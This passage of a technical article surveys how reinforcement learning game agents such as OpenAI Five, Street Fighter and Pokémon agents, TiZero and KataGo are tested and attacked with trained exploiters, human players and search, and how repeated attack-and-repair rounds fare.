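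Huang and colleagues scored the variety of exploiters in each league by how much their average units and technologies differed. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229, compared with 0.002 for those in the rebuilt league. Because the score measures behaviour, it shows that ROA-Star's exploiters built different armies, but not that they exposed different weaknesses.

### Choosing the settings

A developer who trains exploiters has to decide where they start, when they reset, how long each attempt may last and how much to reward novelty. Each choice can go wrong in two directions, usually with different symptoms:

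| Choice | Error and symptom | Opposite error and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Too weak: exploiters lose almost every game throughout an attempt | Too close to the main agent: exploiters win about half their games with the main agent's own strategies |
| Resets | Too frequent: win rates are still rising when exploiters reset | Too rare: near-copies of one attack fill the league, and the main agent prepares for it against everyone |
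| Budget per attempt | Too small: attempts run out of time, but a longer one beats the same frozen agent | Too large: the main agent goes a long time without a new exploiter to learn from |
| Diversity weight | Too low: new exploiters beat the same opponents in the same way as old ones | Too high: exploiters play in new ways but rarely beat their target |

The training budget is the best thing to check first, because the test is simple. One exploiter keeps training past its limit against a frozen main agent. If it starts to win, the other exploiters need more time or a stronger starting point. If longer training takes too much compute, exploiters can continue from promising predecessors, as in TStarBot-X, or use the main agent's own estimates.

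No single starting point avoids both errors, so it makes sense to use several, as ROA-Star does. Their proportions can change during training. Human-imitating agents are useful starting points early on, when they can still compete with the main agent. Later exploiters may need to start from the main agent itself or follow a specific plan. An exploiter needs enough time between resets to catch up with the main agent, so one that starts with the main agent's skills can be reset more often.

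The diversity term should come last, since it cannot help exploiters that are too weak to win. A developer can tune its weight on a smaller game where exploitability can be calculated exactly, but the best weight in one game may be a poor choice in another. In the full game, it is safer to judge the weight by whether the main agent improves against opponents that took no part in its training.

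## How OpenAI found weaknesses in its Dota 2 agents

OpenAI Five, which trained from June 2018 to April 2019, had no exploiters. OpenAI partly made up for this by training the agent against its past versions, randomizing the conditions of training games, and having people try to beat it. The first two methods were automatic, but a weakness that people found could enter training only if a developer changed the training games to include it, because there was no frozen copy of a person to practise against, as there is with an exploiter.

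In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, which has its own abilities and earns gold to buy items. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. A team wins by destroying the other team's main building, the Ancient.

### Past versions as opponents

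OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against past versions so that it would not forget how to beat older strategies, a problem that OpenAI calls strategy collapse. Berner and colleagues give each past version i a quality score q_i and choose among the versions with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ_j e^(q_j).

When the current agent beats version i, that version's score falls:

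q_i ← q_i − η/(N p_i),

where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. When the current agent loses, no score changes. Every ten training iterations, a copy of the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

A made-up pool of three versions shows the effect of one win:

| Version | Score | Chance of selection | Fall in score if the agent beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
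| A | 0 | 66.5% | 0.005 |
| B | −1 | 24.5% | 0.014 |
| C | −2 | 9.0% | 0.037 |

If the agent beats C, C's score falls by 0.01/(3 × 0.09) = 0.037, to −2.037, and its chance of selection drops from 9.0% to 8.7%. The agent meets A about seven times as often as C, but each win against A lowers A's score by only about a seventh as much. These effects cancel, so how fast an opponent's score falls depends only on how often the agent beats it. If the agent beats C 95% of the time and A 50% of the time, C's score falls nearly twice as fast as A's.

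Under this rule, the agent faces a past version more and more often if it keeps losing to it, whereas AlphaStar's PFSP chooses opponents based on the agent's current win rate against them. Suppose 1,000 past versions start with equal scores, and the agent beats 999 of them 95% of the time but the last one only 10% of the time. If no new versions joined, the last one's share of the games against past versions would grow from 0.1% to about 7% after 500,000 such games and 83% after a million. OpenAI Five could play a million in two days. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (2019), it averaged 250 years of play per day, which is nearly 3 million 45-minute games, and a fifth of those were against past versions.

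The rule can only select past versions in the pool. Each of them learned to beat the agents of its own time, so its strategy isn't aimed at the current agent. When a past version wins, this is usually because the current agent has forgotten something or never learned to counter a style that an earlier version happened to use. But an exploiter can learn a strategy that no version has tried.

This difference matters for OpenAI Five because its versions played in similar ways. Berner and colleagues describe early versions that sought large group fights and fell far behind if the other team avoided them. Later versions learned to gather resources when they were losing, but they still relied heavily on group fights. Playing against a pool of these versions gives little practice against opponents who avoid group fights for an entire game.

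### Randomized games

OpenAI began to randomize its training games after people confused an early agent. Peng's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) describes an exercise in which the agent had to hunt down a human-controlled hero on a circular island. People escaped easily because they moved in ways that the agent's training opponents did not. The developers then made heroes in the training games speed up, slow down or sometimes lose the ability to walk, and the agent started to beat people.

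The same remedy seemed to work on a known weakness. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five* (2018) describes a test player who consistently beat the company's one-against-one bot but started to lose after OpenAI increased the randomization. The bot also trained more during this period, so the randomization may not have been the only cause.

For OpenAI Five, the developers varied several things:

- **Heroes.** Each side got a random team from the 17 heroes that the agent could play.
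- **Starting attributes.** Heroes began with slightly different levels, gold, armour, speed and other qualities.
- **Items.** Hand-written rules bought the same items for a given hero in every real match. In training, OpenAI randomly removed some and inserted others that people often buy for that hero. This was the only use of human games in the whole system.
- **Lanes.** Each hero had to stay in a random subset of lanes until a random time, and lost reward for every second it spent elsewhere.

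OpenAI also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a large reward to the team that kills it. The agents had learned to avoid Roshan while they were weak, and they kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough to kill it. OpenAI solved this problem by sometimes making Roshan easy to kill, but Peng reports that the agents then wasted time checking on it and attacked it whenever they saw a chance.

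OpenAI added the lane rule because all five heroes kept moving down one lane together, which won fights but gave up the resources in the other two. However, when Berner and colleagues compared training with and without the rule, it made little difference. This comparison does not show whether the rule made the agent harder to exploit, because the paper's ablations generally measure skill with TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, based on games against other agents. Most of those agents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and none was trained to punish a team for staying together.

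Random variation is also a poor way to find a good attack. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a team with randomly chosen items will probably play worse than one with the standard set. The agent therefore met unusual items, but seldom faced opponents that had a strong plan for using them. An exploiter could choose the most harmful item and practise with it for thousands of games. Most of the randomization also changed the conditions of a game but left the policy to decide how to play, and the same policy usually controlled both teams.

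### The one-against-one bot in 2017

OpenAI's earlier bot is the clearest example of which weaknesses people found and which self-play found. It played a one-on-one version of Dota 2 in which both players use the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and the first to kill the opponent twice or destroy a tower wins. On 7 August 2017, the bot beat Pajkatt 2–1, losing only the game in which he bought an early magic wand. The wand gains charges when a nearby opponent casts spells, and its owner can use those charges to restore health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had no experience of early wands.

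After OpenAI added the early wand to the list of permitted purchases, the bot learned to play against it through self-play. On Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting its main attack spell from places he could not see. A spell cast out of sight gives the opponent's wand no charge, a rule the developers hadn't known. The bot had probably learned to play against wands in general, not just to avoid Pajkatt's trap. Sumail never beat Thursday's bot, but he won two of three games against Wednesday's version.

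The bot found another exploit on its own through self-play. On Wednesday afternoon, the developers saw that the latest bot was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. They considered going back to an older version, but the new bot played the rest of the game excellently. It was baiting its own copies, which attacked too eagerly when it looked weak. With further training, it learned to counter the trick, and the problem went away. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game. The combination was ready twenty minutes before the professional Arteezy arrived, and it beat him 10–0.

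Self-play could discover baiting and then a defence against it because any copy of the bot could let itself lose health, but no copy could buy an early wand until a person changed the list. Baiting also shows a temporary drawback of training only against copies. Giving up health to tempt an opponent helps only if the opponent takes the bait and is otherwise harmful.

At the public event that week, players tried to beat the bot by any means they could think of. htxt (2017) reports that Valve, which makes Dota 2, offered 50 prizes for a win and that players had claimed all of them by the end of the night. According to Dot Esports, the winners were not professionals. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three kinds:

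- **Pulling creeps.** A player repeatedly attracted the bot's creeps as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map. Without their support, the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Outrunning the bot.** An orb of venom and a wind lace made the player fast enough to get an early kill, and the player then needed only one more.
- **An early burst of spells.** Several strong players killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

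The third relied mostly on skill, but the first two were plans that the bot's copies had apparently never used against it. One prize winner told other fans that the general approach was to take the first tower, which fits the creep-pulling exploit. Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, lost ten games in a row that week, while much weaker players won prizes. The weaker players most likely succeeded because they were looking for unusual strategies that worked, and had many attempts between them.

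OpenAI wrote that it could fix these exploits the same way as the early wand. It did not expect this to be enough for five against five, where an agent would have to cope with strange situations it had never seen.

### People against OpenAI Five

OpenAI used people to test the five-hero agent throughout its development. In August 2018 the agent won two games against a team of former professionals and commentators, and OpenAI then let the audience choose the agent's heroes for a third. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (2018) reports that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. The agent lost after 36 minutes. The audience's choices were a serious handicap but hardly revealed a blind spot, since the agent's estimate was low from the start. The agent could also avoid this handicap in other games by choosing its own heroes.

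Later that month, OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in Vancouver. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) proposed more training, fixing bugs and removing hand-written rules from the agent, but not training opponents to attack it. With much more training, the agent won all 12 games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams between October 2018 and April 2019. The last two were against the world champions, OG.

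None of these teams played more than four games, which left little time to find a weakness and then use it again. According to Irpan (2019), the OG player N0tail was confident that his team would win at least one of five more games, and said that with 50 games they would "start winning very very reliably". He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. Irpan expected that once OpenAI let the public play against the agent, someone would find an odd strategy that it handled badly.

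### The public Arena

OpenAI let anyone play against the agent from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called Arena, partly to find out how exploitable the agent was. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once. Its first loss, to the Thai professional team Alpha Red, came after 459 games. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, only three teams beat the agent in its first 1,000 games.

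Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games that count as wins for OpenAI Five, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding these games lowers its win rate only slightly, from 99.4% to about 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). People mostly leave when they are losing, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

The average team played only 2.3 games, so the overall rate mostly reflects first encounters with the agent. A more revealing figure, reported by GamesBeat, is the 24% win rate of teams that won at least once. Those 29 teams had 42 wins, so they played about 175 games between them. Counting only teams that won makes them look better than they were, but their win rate still shows that the agent was far from unbeatable for the best or most inventive opponents.

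One team won ten games in a row. Berner and colleagues' totals leave 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams, so at most four of them won more than once. If those totals are correct, Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) is wrong to report that three other teams each won three in a row. Counting by team may understate how many people could repeat a win, though. GamesBeat reports 115 winning players, and 29 teams of five with no shared members would have had 145, so some players probably won with more than one team.

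The team with ten wins used a strategy called split-pushing, in which players attack buildings in separate lanes and avoid group fights. ONE Esports, which does not name the team, describes several parts of the plan:

1. The players killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these reached their base. Dota 2 buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent's heroes had trouble finishing an attack.
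2. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and leave.
3. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the agent's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before its heroes came back to defend.

This is a second-hand account of one team, but it matches what is known about the agent's training. The strategy avoids the group fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest. OpenAI Five's past versions also tended to fight in groups, so playing against them gave it little practice against opponents who avoided such fights. The lane rule was the part of the randomization that came closest to preparing it, since it made the heroes spread out. But that rule applied only until a random time in each game, and it did not teach any opponent to win by avoiding fights until the end.

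Invisibility was a known weakness, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought the agent could still learn to handle it. He contrasted it with the agent's hand-written rules, which he called a clear weakness that training would not change. These rules covered what to buy and when, including the wards that let a team see more of the map. An exploiter could have found weaknesses in the rules, but the agent could not have changed them by playing against it. A developer would have had to change the rules or replace them with something the agent could learn.

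Players could reuse whatever worked because the agent stayed the same all weekend. In a Reddit question-and-answer session opened during the event, the developers explained that they had exported a frozen copy a few days earlier and that it would not learn from the public games. Developer David Farhi added that human games would have little influence anyway, because the agent played millions of games against itself. Early in the event, the public games combined amounted to less play than about a minute of training.

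Adding recordings of the defeats to training would therefore not have been enough. The developers would have had to give those games much more weight or build an opponent that plays the same strategy. A recording shows how one team beat one version of the agent, but it cannot respond when the agent tries something new. OpenAI turned the agent off the day after the event, so it never received the fix that had worked against the early wand in 2017. It is unknown whether OpenAI Five could have learned to counter split-pushing, or how much other skill it would have lost in doing so.

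### A stronger agent from the same recipe

OpenAI then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. During the ten months of the original run, the developers had changed the game version, the network and the training code more than twenty times, transferring the old agent into the new setup each time. They wanted to check how much time and computing power these transfers had saved. Rerun used the final setup from the beginning, took about two months and needed roughly a fifth of the original run's computing power. Once trained, it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

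If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, Rerun's 98% win rate is an average score of 0.96. Since the two sides play nearly the same game, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least about 0.96 out of a possible 1. But this number is little evidence about the kind of weaknesses that people found in the Arena. Rerun trained by self-play to be good at Dota 2, not to beat OpenAI Five in particular, so it may have won simply by doing most things better. The final OpenAI Five had beaten its August 2018 version in 99.9% of games, although that test used a newer version of the game, which favoured the later agent. Such lopsided results are common between a strong agent and a stronger one, and they don't identify a particular mistake that the loser could fix.

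The result is even weaker evidence about Rerun's own exploitability. Rerun was trained with the same method and final setup as OpenAI Five, so it may have had many of the same weaknesses. Although it beat OpenAI Five almost every time, it could still have lost to a team that split up, turned invisible and attacked the buildings. OpenAI could have checked this by letting the Arena's winners play Rerun or by training an exploiter against it. But the Arena was OpenAI Five's last public demonstration, and OpenAI ended Rerun's training once it had shown that the final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's strength.

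## Testing a trained agent with new opponents

OpenAI never trained an exploiter against OpenAI Five or Rerun, but it could have done so at any time after their training ended. To run such a test, a developer freezes the finished agent and trains a new exploiter against it. The test is just as useful for an agent trained in a league, because it shows whether the agent can cope with exploiters in general or only with those it has already faced.

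### The procedure

The frozen agent should play exactly as it would in real use. This can take a lot of computation if the agent searches ahead before each move. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes such an agent, SearchBot, for the seven-player board game Diplomacy. Training an exploiter against SearchBot would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained it against a network that imitated SearchBot. The exploiter scored at least 42% against copies of this network, where seven equal players would average 14%. SearchBot itself was almost certainly harder to exploit, so the result is weak evidence of how well an exploiter would do against it.

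The exploiter then needs a starting point from which it can win at least some games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tries two. One exploiter learns without access to the target's internals, and the other starts from the target's own networks. The second has the target's skills from the beginning, but probably also its blind spots, like the ROA-Star exploiters that started from the main agent.

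One training run is rarely enough, so developers repeat the attack with several seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. They can also vary the method. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different algorithms and starting points and reports the strongest. If the seats in a game differ, each needs its own exploiter, as in the tests of a Liar's Poker agent in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025).

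Finally, the developer records the exploiter's win rate throughout its training and plots it against compute. The curve shows whether the exploiter beat the agent and how much training that took. The developer can also compare results for successive versions of the agent. In *Beyond Reasoning*, exploiters gained about 1.0 units per round from a version with little training and about 0.25 from later versions.

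### What success and failure prove

If an exploiter's win rate is clearly above the value of the game, the target has a weakness, and anyone with the frozen copy can check it. The only serious worry is that the exploiter won by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 exploiters, each of which would win half its games in the long run. If each plays 100 test games, the best will win about 59 by chance. The developer should therefore choose the best exploiter with one set of games and measure its win rate with another.

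When an exploiter fails, the developer learns only that this particular search did not find a weakness. Timbers and colleagues measured how much a search can miss by attacking three very simple players of two-player Texas hold'em, whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared their learned exploiter with local best response, a poker-specific search that looks a short way ahead and assumes that both players will only call from then on. The table gives winnings in big blinds per game, added up over both seats:

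| Target | Most that anyone could win | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter won only 69% of what it could have from a player who calls every bet, one of the simplest possible opponents. Local best response did well against that player because its built-in assumption held, but it missed a third of the possible winnings against random play. Running both methods and taking the higher figure would have given a good estimate of the possible winnings every time.

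Repeated failures to beat an agent are also weak evidence that it is robust, partly because an attacker's success depends so much on its settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies attackers that distort what an agent observes, and finds that settings which work against one defence often fail against another. This suggests that reusing an attack tuned for a different agent makes the new agent look safer than it is. For one type of attack, the researchers trained 1,296 attackers per agent, using 432 combinations of settings and three seeds. Few developers could train that many in a large game.

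### Street Fighter agents

The most direct test of league training is in *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for comparing training methods. Li, Ding and colleagues trained agents to play *Street Fighter II*, with Ryu on both sides. Their league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen, the same numbers AlphaStar had for each race. The population methods started from an agent trained without human data against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

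For each method, Li and colleagues froze the agents with the highest Elo ratings. They then trained exploiters with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until the win rate stopped improving. The same settings were in force for every target, and the results are averages over three seeds. Each cell gives the figure for the agent playing on the left, then for the one on the right:

| How the target trained | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
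|---|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning faster | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

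On the left, the league's agent was rated 600 points above the agent from the simplest two-player method, so it should beat that agent in 97% of games. But a new exploiter won 94% of its games against the league's agent, almost as many as the 96% it won against the simpler one. On the right, the league's agent did slightly worse against a new exploiter than the simpler agent did. The differences between the two-player methods are mostly no larger than the variation between seeds. League training made these agents much stronger but barely changed how often they lost to an opponent trained to beat them.

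The result may not carry over to a league of AlphaStar's size. Each AlphaStar learner trained for about 190 billion steps and started from a policy trained on human play. The agents in *FightLadder* were also not especially strong, and on the right, the built-in opponent had a higher rating than any of them.

Human players could also beat the agents. The agents defended sensibly when a human attacked, but a player who stayed defensive and timed low kicks well still won fairly consistently. The exploiters' high win rates therefore didn't depend on reactions that only a machine could have.

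### Pokémon agents

Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *VGC-Bench*, using the official tournament format of competitive Pokémon, where each side has two creatures in play at once. They trained agents to play with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams, using self-play, fictitious play and double oracle. For each number of teams, they attacked the agent with the highest Elo rating. These four agents had all started from an agent that imitated human players, and together they covered all three training methods.

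The exploiters started from the same human-imitating agent, which had won 4, 5 and 13 of its 100 games against the targets for one, three and ten teams. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four targets. The benchmark defines exploitability using the pairing of teams that most favours the exploiter, so for agents that play several teams, this figure may not hold for every pairing.

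The one-team target won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and at least two against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Angliss and colleagues report that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. In the tournament, the target had the highest rating in its group but lost 83 of 100 games to an agent trained by fictitious play without any human data.

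### Agents that search before they play

New exploiters do not always win so easily. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) attacked agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. One was ByteRL, which won a 2022 competition and chooses each move directly with a neural network. Rubin built the others, which sample possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards and search for a good turn before playing.

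Each exploiter trained for 250 rounds. Against ByteRL, the exploiter was winning about 90% of its games within 50 rounds and stayed near that level. The exploiters ended at 61.9% against a version of Rubin's agent that sampled 16 possibilities and 69.3% against one that sampled 64, which is 21 to 28 points lower than against ByteRL. Both versions knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. In separate direct matches against ByteRL, a search agent with this knowledge won 59.6% of its games, while one that treated every available card as equally likely won 50.5%. The versions the exploiters faced were therefore probably somewhat stronger than ByteRL.

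Rubin ran only one attack per agent, so the difference between the two search versions could be due to chance. The gap between them and ByteRL is too large to dismiss as chance, but part of it may come from the attack, which earlier researchers had developed for ByteRL. An attack tuned for the search agents might do better against them.

### When learned opponents help

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured how much harder an agent is to exploit after training against many learned opponents. The opponents were identical apart from their seeds. Training alternated between the opponents, which learned to beat the main agent, and the main agent, which learned to beat all of them. For most experiments, the researchers trained five main agents and attacked each with three new exploiters.

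One of their games was a zero-sum version of the laser-tag game from the PSRO experiments. Exploiters needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to outscore agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many steps against agents that had trained with 80 opponents. Training with 80 opponents took about 80 times as much computing power as self-play, but exploiters that kept training still outscored those agents on average.

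In the other game, Simple Push, an attacker has to work out which of two landmarks the defender is protecting. Exploiters succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending messages, which a perfect player would ignore. Training against two opponents instead of one removed most of the exploiters' advantage, and using up to 16 had no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, so a small population can cover them.

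Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studies a different kind of exploitation, in which one selfish agent takes advantage of a team that tries to share fairly. In each of 100 steps, six agents decide whether to claim one unit of a resource. If only one agent claims it, that agent gets all of it. If several do, they waste a fraction c and split the rest. If none do, the unit goes to the agent that has the least. Savcı divides the selfish agent's total by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything.

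Some teams trained against a fixed opponent that always claims. Others trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters, as in PSRO. Savcı then tested both with new exploiters, and tested teams of the second kind with the always-claiming script as well:

| Waste (c) | Fixed-opponent team, new exploiter | Exploiter-pool team, new exploiter | Exploiter-pool team, script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
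| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Training against learned exploiters clearly reduced how much a new exploiter could take. The growing pool may not have been essential, because training against a single exploiter that kept learning worked about as well as the pool at the two lower levels of waste, where Savcı compared them.

The last column shows that a team can still be exploitable when a learned exploiter fails against it. At c = 0.9, the new exploiter took 20% of the resource (1.20 times a fair share), while a script that claims every time took 66%. The exploiter had learned that the team punishes early claims by claiming too, so it waited until the last quarter of the game. The script kept claiming, and the team's punishment was too weak to stop it from profiting. Savcı therefore reports the worse of the two results. The comparison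 between training methods uses only the learned exploiter, so the exploiter pool's advantage at high waste may not hold against the script.

### Why the results are compatible

*FightLadder* and *VGC-Bench* report how often an exploiter wins at the end of its training, while Czempin and Gleave mainly measure how long it takes to get ahead. An agent can take twice as long to exploit and still lose 94% of its games in the end. In Czempin and Gleave's laser-tag experiments, a larger population delayed the exploiters but didn't stop them. Li and colleagues trained every exploiter until it stopped improving and reported only the final win rates, which would not reveal such a delay.

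The games also differ in how many kinds of attack they allow. In Savcı's game, an agent has two choices at each step, and a team member can always reduce a selfish agent's gain by claiming as well, so a small pool of exploiters can cover much of what an opponent might try. In Street Fighter or Pokémon, a new exploiter has far more plans to choose from, and it only needs one that the earlier exploiters missed.

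Delaying an attacker helps more if the developer limits the number of games that anyone can play against the agent, as Czempin and Gleave point out. But attackers who can download the agent and practise on their own computers can usually double their training.

### Human testers and searches for many failures

Once an exploiter has found one winning plan, training gives it little incentive to find another. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for many different failures at once. It looks for starting positions from which the agent plays badly, rather than training an opponent. The researchers applied it to TiZero, a football agent that had trained for 45 days to control every player on a team except the goalkeeper.

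MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and pairs each cell with 51 reference players. These are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in bots. For each of the 8,160 combinations, it keeps the worst starting position found so far. In every round it takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and calculates

estimated regret = reference player's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself,

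where a goal counts +1 and a conceded goal −1. If the new position has a higher average over four short games than the stored one for its combination, it replaces it.

From random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference players. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a weaker player did better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues watched recordings of the worst cases and saw TiZero pass to players who were clearly offside, shoot into its own goal and fail to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better position.

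These positions would not necessarily occur in a match, and an opponent might be unable to bring them about. The search also keeps the highest of many scores, each based on only four games, so luck will exaggerate some of them. An exploiter that wins from the normal kick-off has neither problem. The methods are therefore most useful together, and human testers add something different again:

| Method | What it finds best | What it costs | What it may miss |
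|---|---|---|---|
| New exploiter | A complete plan that wins from the normal start | Often millions of training steps | Plans that take long practice, and other weaknesses once one plan works |
| Human testers | Simple plans that people can explain and repeat | Skilled players' time, or public access to the agent | Plans that need inhuman precision or very many attempts |
| Search over starting positions | Many different mistakes | Many short games, and a simulator that can set up any position | Plans that unfold over a whole match |

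Timbers and colleagues' chess and Go attacks each used 68 TPUs for a day. People need far fewer games because they can form a theory about an agent after watching it lose once. The split-pushing team in OpenAI's Arena presumably did this. A developer could also combine the methods, for example by starting an exploiter in a bad position that MADRID found and gradually moving the start back towards kick-off.

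### What a test report should state

A statement that an exploiter won 60% of its games is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the developer tried. A useful report would include:

- **The target:** its version, the seats, maps or teams it played, and how much it searched before each move. Rubin's attacks, for example, faced less search than the agent uses in competition, so the competition version's resistance is unknown.
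- **The exploiter's advantages:** its starting point, and whether it could see the target's network or hidden information in the game.
- **The budget:** the training steps and computing power for each attack, preferably also as a share of what the target's training used, with the full curve of results.
- **Every attempt:** the number of seeds and settings, including those that failed, and the rule for choosing which result to report. Rubin's attack on ByteRL averaged 90.1% over its last five evaluations but peaked at 97.0%.
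- **A check on the search:** whether the same procedure finds a weakness that the developer already knows about, and whether simple scripts do better.
- **The attack itself:** recordings and a description, so that others can tell whether two exploiters found the same weakness.

A made-up summary might read: "Ten exploiters started from an agent trained to imitate humans, and each trained for 5% as long as the target. The best won 58% of 2,000 new games against the target, and its win rate was still rising when training stopped. The median exploiter won 44%. In an earlier trial, the same procedure found a planted weakness in seven of ten runs." A reader could conclude that the target has a weakness, that most exploiters trained this long miss it, and that longer training would probably do better.

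## Why weaknesses survive repeated attack and repair

When an exploiter beats a finished agent, the developer can train the agent against that exploiter and then test it with another. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in the board game Go, with KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. For about two years, nearly every repair stopped the attack that had prompted it, but each time a newly trained exploiter found another way to win.

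### The cyclic attack

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained exploiters against it. The exploiters started from random play and faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as they began to win. One exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead by luring it into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games.

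Another exploiter, trained against the patched program, found the cyclic attack. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a group of connected stones is removed from the board when no empty point is left next to it. The exploiter places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it tries too late. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

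This exploiter won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that training it took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The exploiter itself loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

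The cyclic attack also worked without the rule against early passing, so KataGo had this weakness all along. The earlier exploiter had missed it because passing was an easier way to win.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternating between exploiter and defender. Each of their nine rounds had two steps:

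1. **Repair.** The latest version of KataGo, the defender, trained until its win rate against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter levelled off. It played 18% of its games against that exploiter and the rest against itself.
2. **Attack.** The exploiter continued training from its previous version, now against the repaired defender.

The first defender started from the original KataGo, and the first exploiter started from the original cyclic exploiter. Games from earlier rounds stayed in the defender's training data, so it also kept practising against old attacks.

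With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the exploiter it had trained against and all earlier ones. At 256 visits, it won more than 95% of games against the latest exploiter, though seldom 100%. But the ninth-round exploiter won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

That exploiter's training took 26% as much computing power as the defender's. The exploiter's total includes the original cyclic exploiter and all nine rounds, while the defender's includes KataGo's original training and every exploiter it had trained against. The last round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), less than 4% of the defender's total of 28,296.

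Tseng and colleagues also trained an exploiter outside the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original exploiter, saved before it learned the cyclic attack. With less than 5% of the defender's computing power, the new exploiter won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. It also learned a cyclic attack, in which it leaves many of its own stones open to capture. At the decisive moment, the defender strengthens a link in its ring instead of capturing any of those stones, and then loses the whole ring.

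Another exploiter, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% of its games against the defender at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost almost every game at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did protect against separately trained exploiters when the defender looked far enough ahead.

### Hand-made positions and other networks

KataGo's developers had begun their own repair in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

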